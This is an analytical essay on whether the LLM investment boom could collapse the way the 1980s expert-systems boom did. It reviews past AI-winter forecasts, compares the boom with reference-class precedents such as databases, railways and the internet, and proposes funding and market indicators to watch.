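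Some of these models don't need a data centre. In April 2024 Claude 3 Opus had the best score on a test of knowledge about teaching, 76 percent, and cost $15 per million input tokens. About a year later Qwen 3 8B, an open-weight model, almost matched that score at 3.5 cents per million, less than a four-hundredth of the price, according to *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025). Qwen 3 8B has about eight billion weights, which take up around 4 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

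Running AI models on personal devices is the closest parallel to the PCs that replaced Lisp machines. If people did most of their AI work on computers they already owned, data centres would lose customers and Nvidia would lose its main market. So far the economics are less favourable to personal devices than they were in the 1980s. A chip in a data centre can serve many customers in turn, while a laptop is idle for most of the day. Agents that run for hours also need more memory and speed than a laptop has. Short, private tasks are the most likely to move to personal devices.

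### Who would gain and who would lose

The amount of AI computing power a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, though the gains came in spurts. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much after three years, so the owner of a three-year-old chip has to cut prices by about 70 percent to match the hardware cost of a new one. Owners can avoid the cut only while computing power is scarce. CoreWeave and Oracle are especially exposed because their debts do not shrink as their chips age.

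Chipmakers have done well because demand has grown faster than prices have fallen. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. Because a dollar buys about 49 percent more computing power each year, this implies that spending on chips has risen by about 68 percent a year. If growth in the computing power sold slowed to below 49 percent a year, spending would fall even though customers were still buying more computing. Nvidia's revenue would fall sooner if Google and Amazon kept gaining market share.

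How much LLM developers benefit from falling computing costs depends largely on their contracts. Anthropic's commitments run until 2045. If the contracts fix the price of computing, a competitor that signs later could get the same computing power for much less, but if they let Anthropic move to newer chips, it would share in the savings. OpenAI is in the same position. Both companies would gain more from cheaper computing if customers kept paying extra for the best model.

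Companies that build products on LLMs, and the businesses that use those products, face the least risk. They own few chips and can often switch to a cheaper model, though they have to test it first. A law firm that uses an LLM to check contracts would benefit from a price war, even one that bankrupted the model's developer, as long as another company offered a suitable model.

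## How earlier warnings of a new AI winter turned out

People have been warning of an AI winter since 1984, often for reasons that are still common today. If the 1980s are a good guide to later booms, forecasts based on that decade should have a reasonable record by now. But most of the well-known warnings lack a date, a test, or both, so they can't be judged right or wrong.

### The 1984 panel

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case for 1989 in which every start-up had failed, DARPA's self-driving vehicle project had collapsed and the Japanese government had withdrawn from computing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records that he then said he thought neither this outcome nor a milder one very likely. Mitchell quotes the scenario without that remark and adds that a new winter began about five years later, which wrongly credits McDermott with a forecast.

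Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described". This is a little generous. The scenario was right about the slump in the market, but too sweeping about the vendors and a few years early about research. DARPA did give up on its vehicle in 1987, and when Mitchell was looking for work after finishing her PhD in 1990, she had been told to keep the term "artificial intelligence" off her applications. But Japan's project ran until 1992, the best-known shell vendors outlived the decade, and researchers submitted more papers to AAAI's conference in 1990 than in 1986.

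Renaming projects, another part of the scenario, began before any winter did. An audience member from a very large company said that its four-person AI group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems" to control expectations. Renaming is therefore a weak sign that a field is in trouble.

Other speakers did make forecasts. Roger Schank, a Yale researcher who had started his own company, expected large companies' AI groups to disappoint because many of their members had barely studied AI. He thought the companies' presidents would then complain to senior defence officials, and research would suffer. Many groups disappointed and DARPA cut its AI budget, but Jack Schwartz's low opinion of expert systems contributed at least as much to the cuts as those disappointments did.

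Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among expert systems companies and makers of AI hardware. He also thought government funding would hold steady or grow. When somebody reminded him that DARPA had abandoned its speech research in the 1970s, he said there was no chance of a repeat, but three years later the agency cut its AI funding sharply.

John McDermott, who wrote XCON, thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than turn against AI. He expected the list of working systems to be much longer within a few years, and it was, but the vendors still failed and DARPA's AI budget was still cut.

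The panel's speakers drew on what they knew of the companies, the researchers and the funding agencies. Expert systems had not yet collapsed, so the panel's better forecasts are no evidence that the expert systems comparison works.

### Driverless cars and the warnings of 2018

In May 2018, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018) published the next widely read warning, *AI winter is well on its way*. He gave two main reasons. The first was that driverless cars were falling short of their promises, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The second was that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, seemed to be gaining little from more computing power. He thought image recognition had stopped improving much once networks used about 100 times the computing power of AlexNet, the network that had started the boom in 2012. He also saw a sign of fading confidence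 in the tweets of Andrew Ng, a prominent enthusiast, which had fallen from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018.

Piekniewski compared the coming AI winter to a stock market crash, almost certain but impossible to time, and thought it would come "perhaps sooner rather than later". He didn't count sold-out conferences as evidence against this because he thought hype lagged behind events. The 1980s boom supports him on that point, since AAAI's conference still drew a large crowd in 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed. But his forecast is almost impossible to disprove, because it has no deadline and discounts the most visible evidence against it.

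He was right about driverless cars, one of his reasons for expecting a winter. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, and Google's Waymo served only five major American cities in 2025. Yet no AI winter followed, which suggests that inflated claims and disappointing returns in one prominent use of AI are not enough to cause one. He was wrong about larger networks, because LLMs came from training far bigger networks on far more text.

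In an October follow-up, *AI winter*, Piekniewski was "pretty certain" that "software 2.0" would share the fate of expert systems. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, had been promoting this idea, in which people train programs instead of writing them. It reminded Piekniewski of the Fifth Generation project's hope that computers would program themselves. So far, his prediction has been badly wrong. LLMs are trained programs, and customers now pay tens of billions of dollars a year to use them. The promises sounded similar, but the Fifth Generation project relied on logical rules, while software 2.0 relies on learning from data.

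In the same follow-up, Piekniewski wrote that AI had not yet beaten the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a claim that was much easier to test. Three days later, he added a note that OpenAI had apparently done it.

His original post had nearly a quarter of a million views within six months. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) cited him and gave the same example of driverless cars, so the two warnings were hardly independent. The following year, some observers worried about the $570 million that the AI laboratory DeepMind had cost Google's parent company. The education company DeepLearning.AI saw little sign of a winter in its article *AI Winter Sets In*. It was right, but it sells AI courses and so had an interest in saying this.

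### Warnings since 2021

In mid-2021, Mitchell wrote that the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue. She based this partly on brittleness, which she saw in both expert systems and neural networks, but she did not say when the next winter would come.

Rodney Brooks (2024), a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told readers to get their thick coats because another AI winter might be "just around the corner". The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) repeated the warning, and IFLScience's *The AI winter is coming in 2024 a top scientist predicts* added a date that Brooks had not given. That date was wrong, since companies kept investing heavily in AI that year. Brooks's original warning can't be disproved, because he wrote only that a winter might come and did not say what would count as one.

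In the same post, he saw early signs that LLMs had perhaps passed the peak of their hype. But Senator's count of AAAI papers shows that researchers' interest, at least, was still growing fast in 2025.

In 2025, Haigh forecast a valuation bust but gave no date for it. Kaplan's forecast of a bust, as the Computer History Museum reported it, also had no date. The fall in AI shares in November 2026 gives both forecasts some support, but it is too recent to count as lasting, and the dire consequences for society that Kaplan expected have not followed.

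The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, does put dates on his predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He predicted that household robots would be mostly demonstrations in 2026 and that nobody would build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, in 2026 or 2027. He doubted that many people would publicly disagree with the second prediction, so he would earn little credit for being right. Both predictions are about what the technology can do, but LLMs can fall well short of human abilities and still sell, as Anthropic's revenue shows. A good record on such predictions is therefore weak evidence about whether a collapse is coming.

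### Claims that can and cannot be scored

Brooks's warning of 2024 is surprising because he is usually very careful with dates. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of predictions about driverless cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Some predict that an event will happen by a given year, and others that it will not happen before a given year.

For example, Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026, he declared this correct ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). Waymo planned to reach ten cities by the end of the year and would have had to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. He counted taxis that get help from remote staff as driverless, which made his prediction less likely to succeed.

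Brooks's predictions about AI are harder to judge. He expected the "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as that thing. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the year. But LLMs are deep learning networks, as he explains in the same post, so on a strict reading the prediction has not yet come true. He also predicted that, no earlier than 2021, venture capitalists would realise that adding deep learning to an idea was not enough to make an investment pay. He conceded that nobody would be able to tell exactly when this happened, which makes the date hard to check.

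Pessimists also have an advantage when they predict that something will not happen before a certain year, because they are right whenever a project runs late. Even so, Brooks thinks his own predictions were slightly too optimistic overall.

He left out one prediction that is relevant to AI shares. On the last day of 2017, Bitcoin reached $14,377, which he thought was insane, and he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He decided against it because the current price made no sense to him and a future one might not either. Similarly, an investor who is sure that AI shares are overpriced can be right without knowing when they will fall.

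In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay from November, Brooks (2026) writes that current machine learning may stop driving new inventions, as steam engines did, but "we do not know" when. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines at scale in 1712 and went on to transform factories, trains and ships. By about 1900 they had stopped driving new inventions because they lost the competition to power cars and were unsuitable for aircraft.

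No event could prove this wrong, because even if neural networks kept improving for 50 years, they might still stop in the 51st. This is not a fault in the essay, since Brooks mainly wants to urge researchers to start work on successors. To make it a forecast, he would have to say something like "by 2032, the best systems for writing software will not use neural networks". His example of steam power is also much milder than the end of expert systems. Steam lost its lead in new inventions, but people kept using it, and power stations still run on steam turbines.

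William Eden predicted an AI winter because he thought AI was too unreliable, would not improve much and might not make enough money. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses his prediction and makes a forecast that can be scored. It gives a 5 percent chance of a winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment.

It is too early to judge that forecast. Minevich's figures, which cover fundraising by AI companies and so only part of all investment, give a rough idea of how far away such a fall is. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, the companies will have raised about $599 billion this year. For the forecast to come true, they would then have to raise less than $300 billion next year, or an average of $75 billion a quarter, compared with $103.3 billion in the latest quarter. Even that fall wouldn't cover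 everything people mean by an AI winter, because investment could halve after a valuation bust while university research continued.

### The record so far

| Warning | Deadline | Main grounds | Kind of collapse | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott's scenario (1984) | 1989 | Excessive expectations | Vendor failure, user abandonment, AI winter | Right about the slump, too sweeping about vendors, early for research |
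| Piekniewski (2018) | None | Driverless cars, limits of larger networks | AI winter | Unscorable, but no winter in eight years |
| Mitchell (2021) | None | Earlier cycles, including expert systems | AI winter | Unscorable |
| Eden, with the test in *The prospect of an AI winter* | 2030 | Unreliability, slow improvement, low profits | AI winter | Open |
| Brooks (2024) | None | Earlier hype cycles | AI winter | Unscorable |
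| Haigh (2025) | None | Railways and the internet | Valuation bust | Unscorable, with some support from November 2026 |
| Kaplan (2025) | None | Expert systems | Valuation bust | Unscorable, with some support from November 2026 |

Only Kaplan's warning rests mainly on expert systems, and it has no deadline, so the comparison has almost no record as a forecasting method. The closest thing to a real test is Piekniewski's remark about software 2.0, and events in the eight years since have contradicted it.

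Seven warnings would be too few for a meaningful success rate even if they all had deadlines. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because people remember striking warnings. Jang (2019) reprinted parts of the 1984 discussion in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* because much of it still sounded current 35 years later. Ohlander's confidence in DARPA's funding is much less quotable, and there may have been many dull warnings that nobody repeated when they failed.

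Suppose a critic had warned every January from 1980 to 2021 that an AI winter would begin within five years. If the winter began in 1987, the warnings from 1983 to 1987 would have been right and the other 37 wrong, or about one in eight correct. The 1984 scenario is more impressive than a warning that was correct by chance because it described how the collapse would happen, but one success is still weak evidence that anybody can predict a winter.

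### Whether the 1970s had a winter

People who expect another AI winter often cite two earlier ones. In the usual account, the first came in the 1970s. Mitchell traces it to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, and to critical reports for the British and American governments. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes major funding cuts as early as the late 1960s and a winter that lasted until the 1980s.

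Haigh accepts that AI had prominent critics in the 1970s but thinks there was no AI winter in that decade. In Communications of the ACM he lists seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, recommended an AI course only for master's students and undergraduates specialising in theory. Ten years later it recommended an AI elective and put Lisp into a core course. Mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books grew steadily through the 1970s. After the 1980s boom, by contrast, they fell by more than two-thirds, and from 1995 to 2010 no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

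This evidence has weaknesses. The number of computer science degrees awarded in the United States rose more than sixfold in the decade to 1981, so AI teaching could have grown while AI's share of the subject shrank. Textbooks also take years to write, so they may reflect earlier enthusiasm. Some laboratories did lose funding, including for Peter Hart's robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, but Hart stayed in AI and became known for an expert system for geologists.

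Cuts of that kind are not an AI winter if the people stay and public attention keeps growing. Haigh's case is therefore fairly strong for the United States. It is weaker for Britain, because the government there commissioned one of the critical reports and he gives little British evidence from the 1970s.

The dispute matters to forecasters because there are so few cases. In the usual history, both booms before deep learning ended in a winter, but in Haigh's only the second did. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one to the number of winters and two to the number of booms, then divides the first total by the second. This gives a three in four chance that the next boom ends in a winter on the usual history, and one in two on Haigh's. Neither figure is very reliable, because the rule treats all booms as alike and a disagreement about one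 decade changes the result by 25 percentage points. Whether the deep learning boom of the 2010s counts as a third case is also unclear, because it grew into the LLM boom instead of ending.

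## Which parts of the comparison help to forecast

Laplace's rule gave such different answers because it was applied to only two AI booms. A forecaster could also compare LLMs with other business software, or with expensive networks such as railways. The past cases a forecaster treats as comparable with the present one are called a reference class, and the choice of class can change a forecast more than any fact about the present case.

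### The outside view

The decision researchers Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described two ways of forecasting in a 1993 article. A forecaster taking the inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the plan and the likely obstacles, while one taking the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school course on decision-making. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they made their estimates, one member, a specialist in such courses, recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this all along, but it hadn't affected his own estimate.

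A forecast based on past technologies should count the ones that succeeded as well as the ones that failed. People who cite expert systems as a precedent usually rely on that single case, and they often pick it because it failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 past technologies attracted wild promises and had many failed trials, and that eight of them collapsed. Someone who looked at all 20 would estimate a 40 percent chance of collapse, but someone who searched only among famous collapses would find eight good matches and miss the 12 technologies that did not collapse. Defenders of the LLM boom make the opposite mistake if they compare it only with the internet, which succeeded.

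A bigger reference class helps only if its members are similar enough to the case being forecast. There have been thousands of software products, but hardly any needed hundreds of billions of dollars of new buildings and chips. Railways needed construction on that scale relative to the economy, but their customers couldn't switch to a cheaper provider as easily as AI customers, who can do it by changing a line of code.

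### Structured analogies

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a procedure that makes it harder to pick a convenient precedent. The textbook chapter *Forecasting by analogy* lists the steps. A facilitator assembles a panel of people who are likely to know of similar situations. Each panelist describes as many of these situations as possible, lists their similarities to and differences from the case in question, and rates how closely each one resembles it. The facilitator then uses a set rule to produce a forecast.

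In *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, Armstrong and Green recommend a version with about ten experts. The facilitator takes the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogy and uses the most common one as the forecast. Armstrong and Green warn against confusing this with the usual practice of finding an analogy to justify a decision somebody already prefers.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested the procedure by asking experts to predict what the parties decided in eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover and a dispute between two countries over water. Without any method, the experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46 percent of forecasts were right, rising to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

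Experts who used no method were no more accurate when they were more confident. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28 percent of their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 percent of their 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, the gap could be due to chance.

Later evidence is favourable but weaker than it looks. Armstrong and Green report in a review that the method reduced errors by about 40 percent on average across ten tests. Eight of those tests were the original conflicts, for which they give a gain of 41 percent. That figure seems to be the relative increase in correct forecasts, from 32 percent to about 45 percent. Wrong forecasts fell from 68 percent to 54 percent, or by only about a fifth.

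Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested a simpler version on business students in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. The students read a disguised description of a real space mission and predicted what share of its objectives it would achieve, choosing from five ranges. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Students working alone scored 23 percent without a method and 27 percent with analogies, or about 12 people in each case. Groups that pooled their analogies scored 57 percent, but there were only about eight groups, and their members had already seen the question. The groups also had two hours and an internet connection, whereas the students working alone without a method had five minutes. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help.

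Kaplan has direct experience of expert systems, and Haigh draws on two analogies, railways and the internet, but neither clearly meets both of the conditions behind the 60 percent figure. Even a panel that met both would face a harder question than the experts in these tests, who chose from a short list of possible decisions. The question of how the LLM boom will end has at least four possible answers, and several could come true at once.

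### How much a shared feature should count

Structured analogies still rely on somebody's sense of which similarities matter. A likelihood ratio makes that judgement explicit. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one outcome is coming than if another is. A forecaster multiplies the odds by it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Failed pilots are a striking resemblance between the two booms, but they could be almost useless for forecasting. If, purely for illustration, the chance of seeing many failed pilots is 90 percent before a technology collapses and 80 percent before it becomes a lasting success, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. A forecaster who started with odds of collapse of 1 to 1 should then move to 1.125 to 1, which raises the chance of collapse from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

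Higher spending by customers who have stayed for a year, for example, might better distinguish lasting successes from collapses. If it occurs before 80 percent of lasting successes, the forecast depends on how often it also occurs before a collapse. The table shows three guesses for that rate.

| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Chance of seeing it before a collapse | Chance of seeing it before a lasting success | Likelihood ratio | Chance of collapse, starting from 50 percent |
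|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many failed pilots | 90 percent | 80 percent | 1.125 | 53 percent |
| Rising repeat spending, low guess | 5 percent | 80 percent | 0.0625 | 6 percent |
| Rising repeat spending, middle guess | 20 percent | 80 percent | 0.25 | 20 percent |
| Rising repeat spending, high guess | 50 percent | 80 percent | 0.625 | 38 percent |

All three guesses make a collapse less likely, but a final chance of 6 percent would justify very different decisions from one of 38 percent. Supporting the low guess would require good sales records from dozens of failed technologies, and few failed companies leave such records. The final chance also depends on the starting odds. Laplace's rule, applied to the usual history of AI, gave a 75 percent chance of a winter, or odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the middle guess of 0.25 gives 0.75 to 1, which is a 43 percent chance instead of 20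 percent.

The ratios of several weak similarities can be multiplied together only if each similarity is separate evidence. If five features with a ratio of 1.125 each were separate evidence, their combined ratio would be 1.8, which would raise the chance of collapse from 50 percent to 64 percent. But in a boom, hype brings in money, and the money pays for pilots, hardware and scarce specialists. Somebody who already knows there is hype learns little from the other four features, so the true combined ratio is probably much closer to 1.125.

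The ratio also depends on what "collapse" means. Rising repeat spending is good evidence against users abandoning the technology, but much weaker evidence against a crash in valuations. Cisco's sales were still growing when its share price crashed in 2000.

### Databases, railways and the internet

Real cases are a better basis for likelihood ratios than invented ones. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables that users can search and combine. In his account, the two technologies had very similar early histories. Both began with bold ideas that many people thought impractical. University and industry laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, start-ups with close ties to universities sold them as software platforms, and their inventors won Turing Awards. Researchers at IBM and the University of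 California, Berkeley did the crucial database work. Oracle, the best-known of the companies that followed, is now among the most successful businesses in the world.

A forecaster in 1983 who knew only those shared features could not have told which industry would last, so the features are also poor evidence about whether the LLM industry will.

Railways and the internet show that a technology can continue to do well after the valuations of its companies collapse. Air Street Press' *AI isn't the dotcom bubble* notes that Britain's railway mania hurt small investors but connected cities, and that telephone companies laid too much fibre-optic cable during the internet boom, which later made broadband cheaper. Its publisher invests in AI companies and so has an interest in a reassuring precedent, but the history is sound. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 78 percent between March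 2000 and October 2002. Over roughly the same period, the share of American adults who were online rose from about half to about three-fifths.

The next table compares these cases on the features that people most often cite.

| Feature | Expert systems | Relational databases | Railways | Internet | Outcome it might help to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Yes | Bold, disputed claims | Yes | Yes | Weak evidence of a valuation bust |
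| Failed trials | Many | Many, as with other software | Many planned lines never built | Many failed start-ups | None |
| Specialised hardware | Lisp machines | A few database computers | Track and engines | Routers and cable | Failure of hardware makers |
| Upkeep | High for each use | High, but shared by many uses | High | High | User abandonment, if upkeep exceeds the benefit |
| Source of funds | Companies, investors and governments | Companies, investors and governments | Mostly shareholders | Shareholders and lenders | Who loses money in a valuation bust |
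| Repeat purchases | Weak for some leading vendors | Strong | Strong | Strong | User abandonment |

Nearly all technologies that attract a lot of money are hyped. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh gives "electronic data processing" and blockchain as examples of buzzwords that disappointed people and faded. But every large company still processes data electronically, so only the phrase faded. Hype may be more useful for forecasting share prices than for forecasting whether a technology will last, because investors who believe inflated claims are likely to pay too much.

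Failed trials don't distinguish the cases either. About a third of the railways that Parliament approved during the mania were never built, and many ordinary software projects failed too.

Specialised hardware is a slightly better guide, but only to what happens to the companies that make it. Britton Lee, founded in 1979, sold computers designed to run databases. Like Symbolics, it lost out to makers of general-purpose machines, and Teradata bought it in 1990. Customers kept using relational databases on other computers. If Nvidia lost its market to cheaper chips, people could likewise keep using LLMs.

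The comparison with databases also makes Haigh's explanation of upkeep look incomplete. Companies that bought databases also had to hire new specialists, called database administrators. They could afford to because one database served payroll, orders and stock control, while each expert system usually did one job. Upkeep therefore matters mainly relative to how much a company gets from the system. LLMs are more like databases in this respect, although a company that writes long instructions for each use loses some of the advantage.

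Government money was important to both the expert systems and database industries. American research agencies helped to pay for Berkeley's database project, and the CIA was an early customer of Oracle. Early public funding is therefore a poor predictor of failure. Debt is more useful for forecasting a valuation bust, because borrowers who can't pay may have to sell assets cheaply, which pushes prices down further.

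Repeat purchases separate expert systems most clearly from the other technologies. Most early adopters of products from Inference, an expert systems vendor, did not buy again, while database customers kept buying and people kept taking trains after railway shares had crashed. But even a company with loyal customers can run into trouble, as Oracle did in 1990, when it cut about a tenth of its staff and lost most of its market value after recording sales too early.

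Repeat purchases are more useful for forecasting than revenue growth, as a Chinese example shows. 虎嗅网's *AGI第一股暴跌90%，AI泡沫终于要破了？* (2026) describes Unisound, whose shares fell from HK$879 to about HK$70 in ten months. Its revenue grew 29 percent in 2025, and the part from LLMs grew more than tenfold, to 610 million yuan. But it mostly sold one-off custom projects. In 2024 it kept only 68 percent of its customers in one of its two main businesses and 53 percent in the other, compared with 95 percent for a Chinese seller of standard personnel software. At 53 percent a year, only 15 of every 100 customers would remain after three years, compared with 86 at 95 percent.

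Unisound's total revenue also shows that its non-LLM revenue fell by about a third in 2025. Some of the growth in LLM revenue may therefore have come from customers who switched products, or from relabeled old products. The company's uncollected payments equaled almost 90 percent of the year's revenue. But the article is about Unisound because its shares collapsed, so it does not show how many companies with similar accounts did well.

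The whole comparison has the same problem, because expert systems are the only one of the four technologies that most users seem to have stopped buying under its own name. Any feature unique to expert systems, even the word "expert" in their name, will therefore appear to predict failure perfectly. Repeat purchases are a better candidate only because there is an obvious reason they should matter.

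### A study of 914 AI companies

A larger set of cases comes from a study by 动察Beating, a Chinese technology publication, that 虎嗅网 published on 3 December 2026. 动察Beating divided the history of AI since 1956 into 15 fields that investors had favoured in turn, from expert systems and Lisp machines to LLMs and robots. It selected the important companies in each field from industry rankings, stock exchange lists, databases of defunct companies and research reports. The study covers 914 companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and 239 public promises with a target year.

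The team added up each field's funding by year and adjusted it for inflation. Of the 84 yearly totals it could compare with the year before, 14, or one in six, had fallen by more than half. If the risk were the same every year, a field would have a 42 percent chance of at least one such fall within three years.

Funding for business automation fell 86 percent from its 2021 level over the next two years, and funding for computer vision fell 67 percent after 2020. But some fields recovered. Investors returned to self-driving cars even though Cruise, the largest recipient between 2016 and 2021, closed. Companies in the field raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. The later funding was more concentrated. Cruise received 23 percent of the money between 2016 and 2021, while Waymo received 68 percent between 2024 and 2026.

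The one-in-six figure is still only a rough guide to LLMs. In a small field, one large deal can double a year's total and make the next year look like a crash. The bad years also coincided, because interest rates rose and technology shares fell in 2022. The team chose its fields with hindsight, so it left out areas of AI that never attracted much money.

According to the study, money usually moves from one AI field to another instead of leaving AI altogether. It cites Stanford's data on private AI investment, which fell 28 percent, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest one-year fall was 22 percent. These figures match Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

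But the same report's broader measure of AI investment, which includes takeovers, minority stakes and public share offerings, fell 44 percent, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. American consumer prices rose about 12 percent over those two years, so the fall after inflation was almost exactly half. People don't generally call 2023 an AI winter, since it was the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. A fall of half in investment is therefore not proof of a winter.

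Both series start in 2013, so neither covers the slump after the expert systems boom. They also exclude public funding, companies' own research and construction, and all companies already listed on a stock exchange, according to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which uses the same source. If Microsoft and Google stopped building data centres, the series would show little direct effect. Chinese state funds are mostly missing too, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

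Past movement between AI fields is also less reassuring now that one field is so large. Generative AI received $170.9 billion in 2025, half of all private investment in AI. If it received half as much and nothing else changed, the total would fall by a quarter, a larger drop than in any year since the series began.

The study's evidence for the 1980s comes mainly from the history of conferences and companies. It reports that attendance at AAAI's conference fell 74 percent, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, though the 1993 meeting had to compete with another conference. The study concludes that the late 1980s were the only time when money and people left AI together. This agrees with Haigh's view of the 1970s, but it gives forecasters only one case to work from.

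#### Missed deadlines

The study's best-known number is that about 10 percent of AI promises came true on time. Of the 239 promises, the team counted 13 as kept on time, five as kept late, 17 as partly kept and 89 as unkept. The 10 percent is 13 of these 124. The other 115 have no published result, perhaps because many of their deadlines have not arrived. Dividing by all 239 would give 5 percent, but that would unfairly count any promises that are not yet due.

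Elon Musk also has a large effect on the result. He made 78 of the promises, mostly about self-driving cars and robots, and kept five on time. Everyone else kept eight, a success rate of between 7 and 17 percent, depending on how many of Musk's promises are among the 124.

Most AI promises with a date seem to miss that date, and it is hard to say how late they will be. The team suggests that something promised in three years will probably take ten or more, because the unkept promises have already taken a median of 3.7 times as long as promised. But this estimate leaves out the 13 promises that came true on time, out of the 18 that have fully come true so far.

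Missed deadlines are nearly useless for predicting a collapse, because they are common both in fields that recovered, such as self-driving cars, and in fields that did not. Overoptimistic promises about LLMs should lower confidence in the next promise, but they should not much change the estimated odds that customers will leave.

#### A temperature for the boom

The team also built an index of how overheated AI funding is. It combines the time between a company's funding rounds, the growth in valuations, the share of rounds at a lower valuation, the share of rounds above $1 billion, and AI's share of American venture capital. An average year between 2016 and 2026 scores about zero. The index reached 1.01 in 2025 and 2.43 in 2026. When the team left out any one of the five measures, 2026 was still the hottest year.

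This is good evidence that funding is unusually fast and concentrated. The typical gap between rounds was seven months in 2026, down from 15 in 2021, and AI took 83 percent of American venture capital, up from 35 percent. It is less clear that a high score predicts a bust. 2021 scored −0.13 on the index, roughly average, yet private AI investment fell 28 percent over the next two years and several fields lost most of their funding. The team explains that AI did not stand out in 2021 because there was a bubble in technology generally, but the index still did not signal the only downturn it covers.

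### The hype cycle

Many people who expect disappointment followed by recovery are thinking of the hype cycle, which Gartner introduced in 1995. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) explains it as the sum of two curves. One is expectations, which rise quickly and then fall. The other is the technology's maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Their sum peaks early, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs gradually to widespread, productive use.

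The available counts suggest that most technologies do not follow this path, so it is weak evidence that LLMs will have a valuation bust now and lasting use later. Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had identified early and that then moved through the cycle somewhat predictably. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart.

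The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. Together, these figures imply that about half never fall into the trough. These are rough estimates, since they depend on judgments about what counts as a technology and when people are disillusioned with it. But they don't support the idea that recovery after a bust is normal.

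The model is also hard to prove wrong. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen treat the history of AI as many overlapping cycles, and point out that the same technology can go through the cycle several times, as software agents have done since the 1990s. This describes the past fairly, but it lets a forecaster explain any rise as a new cycle and any fall as the trough of an old one. They also write that research offers investors little guidance on when to enter or leave.

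Whether expert systems completed the hype cycle depends on which products are counted. Sales of products called expert systems fell and never recovered, but business rules became common inside ordinary software, which looks more like the full cycle. A forecaster applying the cycle to generative AI would have to decide in advance whether a future product that uses an LLM without mentioning it counts as a recovery.

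### Signs that would change the odds

Forecasters can make the comparison testable by choosing measurements now and deciding which results would change their minds. The thresholds below are rough judgements that another forecaster might reasonably set higher or lower. The starting levels for Anthropic, OpenAI, CoreWeave and American businesses are the 2026 figures given earlier.

| Outcome | Measurement and latest level | Would raise the chance | Would lower the chance |
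|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation bust | AI chip shares, nearly 40 percent below their peak in mid-November | Still falling in mid-2027 while other shares rise | A new peak, with profits growing as fast as prices |
| Valuation bust and vendor failure | Yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds, above 16 percent in October | A missed payment, or lenders refusing new loans | A yield below 10 percent |
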